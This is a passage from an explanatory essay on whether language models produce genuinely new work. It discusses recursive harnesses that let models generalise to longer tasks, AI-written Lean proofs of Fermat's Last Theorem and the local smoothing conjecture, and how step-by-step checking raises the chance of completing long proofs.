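Suppose the task is to count how many of 1,000 questions are about a place. The main model can write a loop that takes 50 questions at a time, calls the model to label them, and adds up the counts. For 8,000 questions, the same loop makes 160 calls instead of 20, but each call still receives 50 questions.

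Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe such calls as *locally in-distribution*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on short tasks only, with and without a harness, and tested it on longer ones.

| Task | Length in training | Length in the test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding repeated items in long conversations | 32,000–64,000 tokens | 2–4 million | up to 64× |
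| Following links in a graph | up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 2–8× |
| Labelling and counting many short texts | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8× |
| Comparing pairs of texts | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4× |

Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short training tasks but improved much less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones. The 64-fold case makes the harness look somewhat better than it is, because millions of tokens don't fit into this model's normal input window and Zhang and colleagues had to extend the window.

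Code was enough for some tasks, such as following links in a graph. The model can write a short search program that works for a graph of any size, and a harness without recursive calls also did well. The recursive version had its clearest advantage in labelling texts, which requires the model to read them. A more ordinary agent harness did badly on labelling tasks, partly because the model had learned habits that work only for short inputs, such as writing out intermediate lists by hand.

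The harness also helped a model apply a strategy from one task to another. After learning to sort questions by type, the model did better at recognising spam, since both tasks involve labelling many short pieces of text and combining the results.

The label "locally in-distribution" is partly a guess. Zhang and colleagues can't check what Qwen saw in pretraining, so they treat a call as familiar if the model handles it reliably. The results are convincing for tasks that divide into independent pieces, but a program in which every function depends on every other is harder to divide.

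### Proofs that no corpus contained

Mathematical proofs offer stronger evidence that AI systems can produce something new. A proof in the programming language Lean is a kind of program, and Lean's built-in checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the proof, which the company published both as ordinary mathematics and in Lean.

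Neither Lean proof existed before the agents wrote it, so no training corpus can have contained either one as a whole. Mathematicians had known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so the agents had an argument to follow, but they had to express it in a far stricter form and fill in steps that human readers take for granted. The local smoothing conjecture had no proof in any form, so the training data can't have included one, which is harder to guarantee for the solution to a new competition problem.

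Almost any long random text is new, so novelty alone isn't impressive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, and a corpus of 100 trillion tokens contains at most 10¹⁴ of them. These sequences matter because they are long, new and correct, and a single wrong step would have made the checker reject them. This rules out the idea that AI systems can only return complete stored solutions.

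It doesn't follow that the pieces were new. Here is a tiny Lean proof that (a + b) + c equals (b + a) + c:

```lean
example (a b c : Nat) : (a + b) + c = (b + a) + c := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]
```

`rw` (which rewrites one expression as another) and `Nat.add_comm` (the fact that a + b = b + a) are each extremely common in Lean code, even if nobody had ever written them together. A long proof could consist of thousands of such familiar steps. Similarly, a program that stores only pairs of neighbouring words can read "the cat sat still" and "a dog sat down" and write "the cat sat down", a new sentence in which every pair of neighbouring words comes from the sentences it read.

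A system that relied only on word pairs would never produce a valid proof, because a step may depend on a definition from a thousand lines earlier. So the systems must have arranged the pieces correctly over long distances. Whether any of the pieces were also new depends on their size. The characters and most of the commands surely weren't new, but some intermediate theorems in the local smoothing proof may have been, as may the idea behind it. Checking this would require comparing the proof with the training data at each of these levels, and the data are secret.

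### What the network adds in a single pass

A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers, which limits the computation available for that token. If it writes out reasoning steps, later passes can use the results of earlier ones. Marinov and colleagues tested some models both with and without written reasoning. One of them, Ministral 3 14B, had the same weights in every test. With unfamiliar symbols and one of the two ways of writing the rules, it identified 32% of the short programs correctly when it answered directly and 91% when it reasoned first. With swapped symbols, the gain was small, from 75% to 79%.

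The small transformers in the arithmetic experiment also had to answer directly, so their trouble with unfamiliar syntax is weak evidence about current AI systems.

Checking each step can make a model much more likely to complete a long proof. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If it writes the proof in one go, the chance of getting every step right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. If a checker reports each error immediately and the model has up to three attempts per step, the chance is better than 99.99%, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice, a model often repeats its mistakes, and a valid step can lead nowhere, so real proofs need much more search than this.

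Search and checking can only select from what the network proposes. Twenty attempts will almost certainly include the right step if its probability is 20%, and almost certainly miss it if its probability is one in a million. When Sharma and Chopra sampled eight answers to each Whitespace problem instead of one, the score stayed at 0%. On AgentScript, Opus could see compiler errors and test results, but even the best setup left 40 of the 100 tasks only partly solved. The successful proofs imply that the networks gave useful steps a reasonable probability when the surrounding text was new, though the steps themselves may have been familiar.
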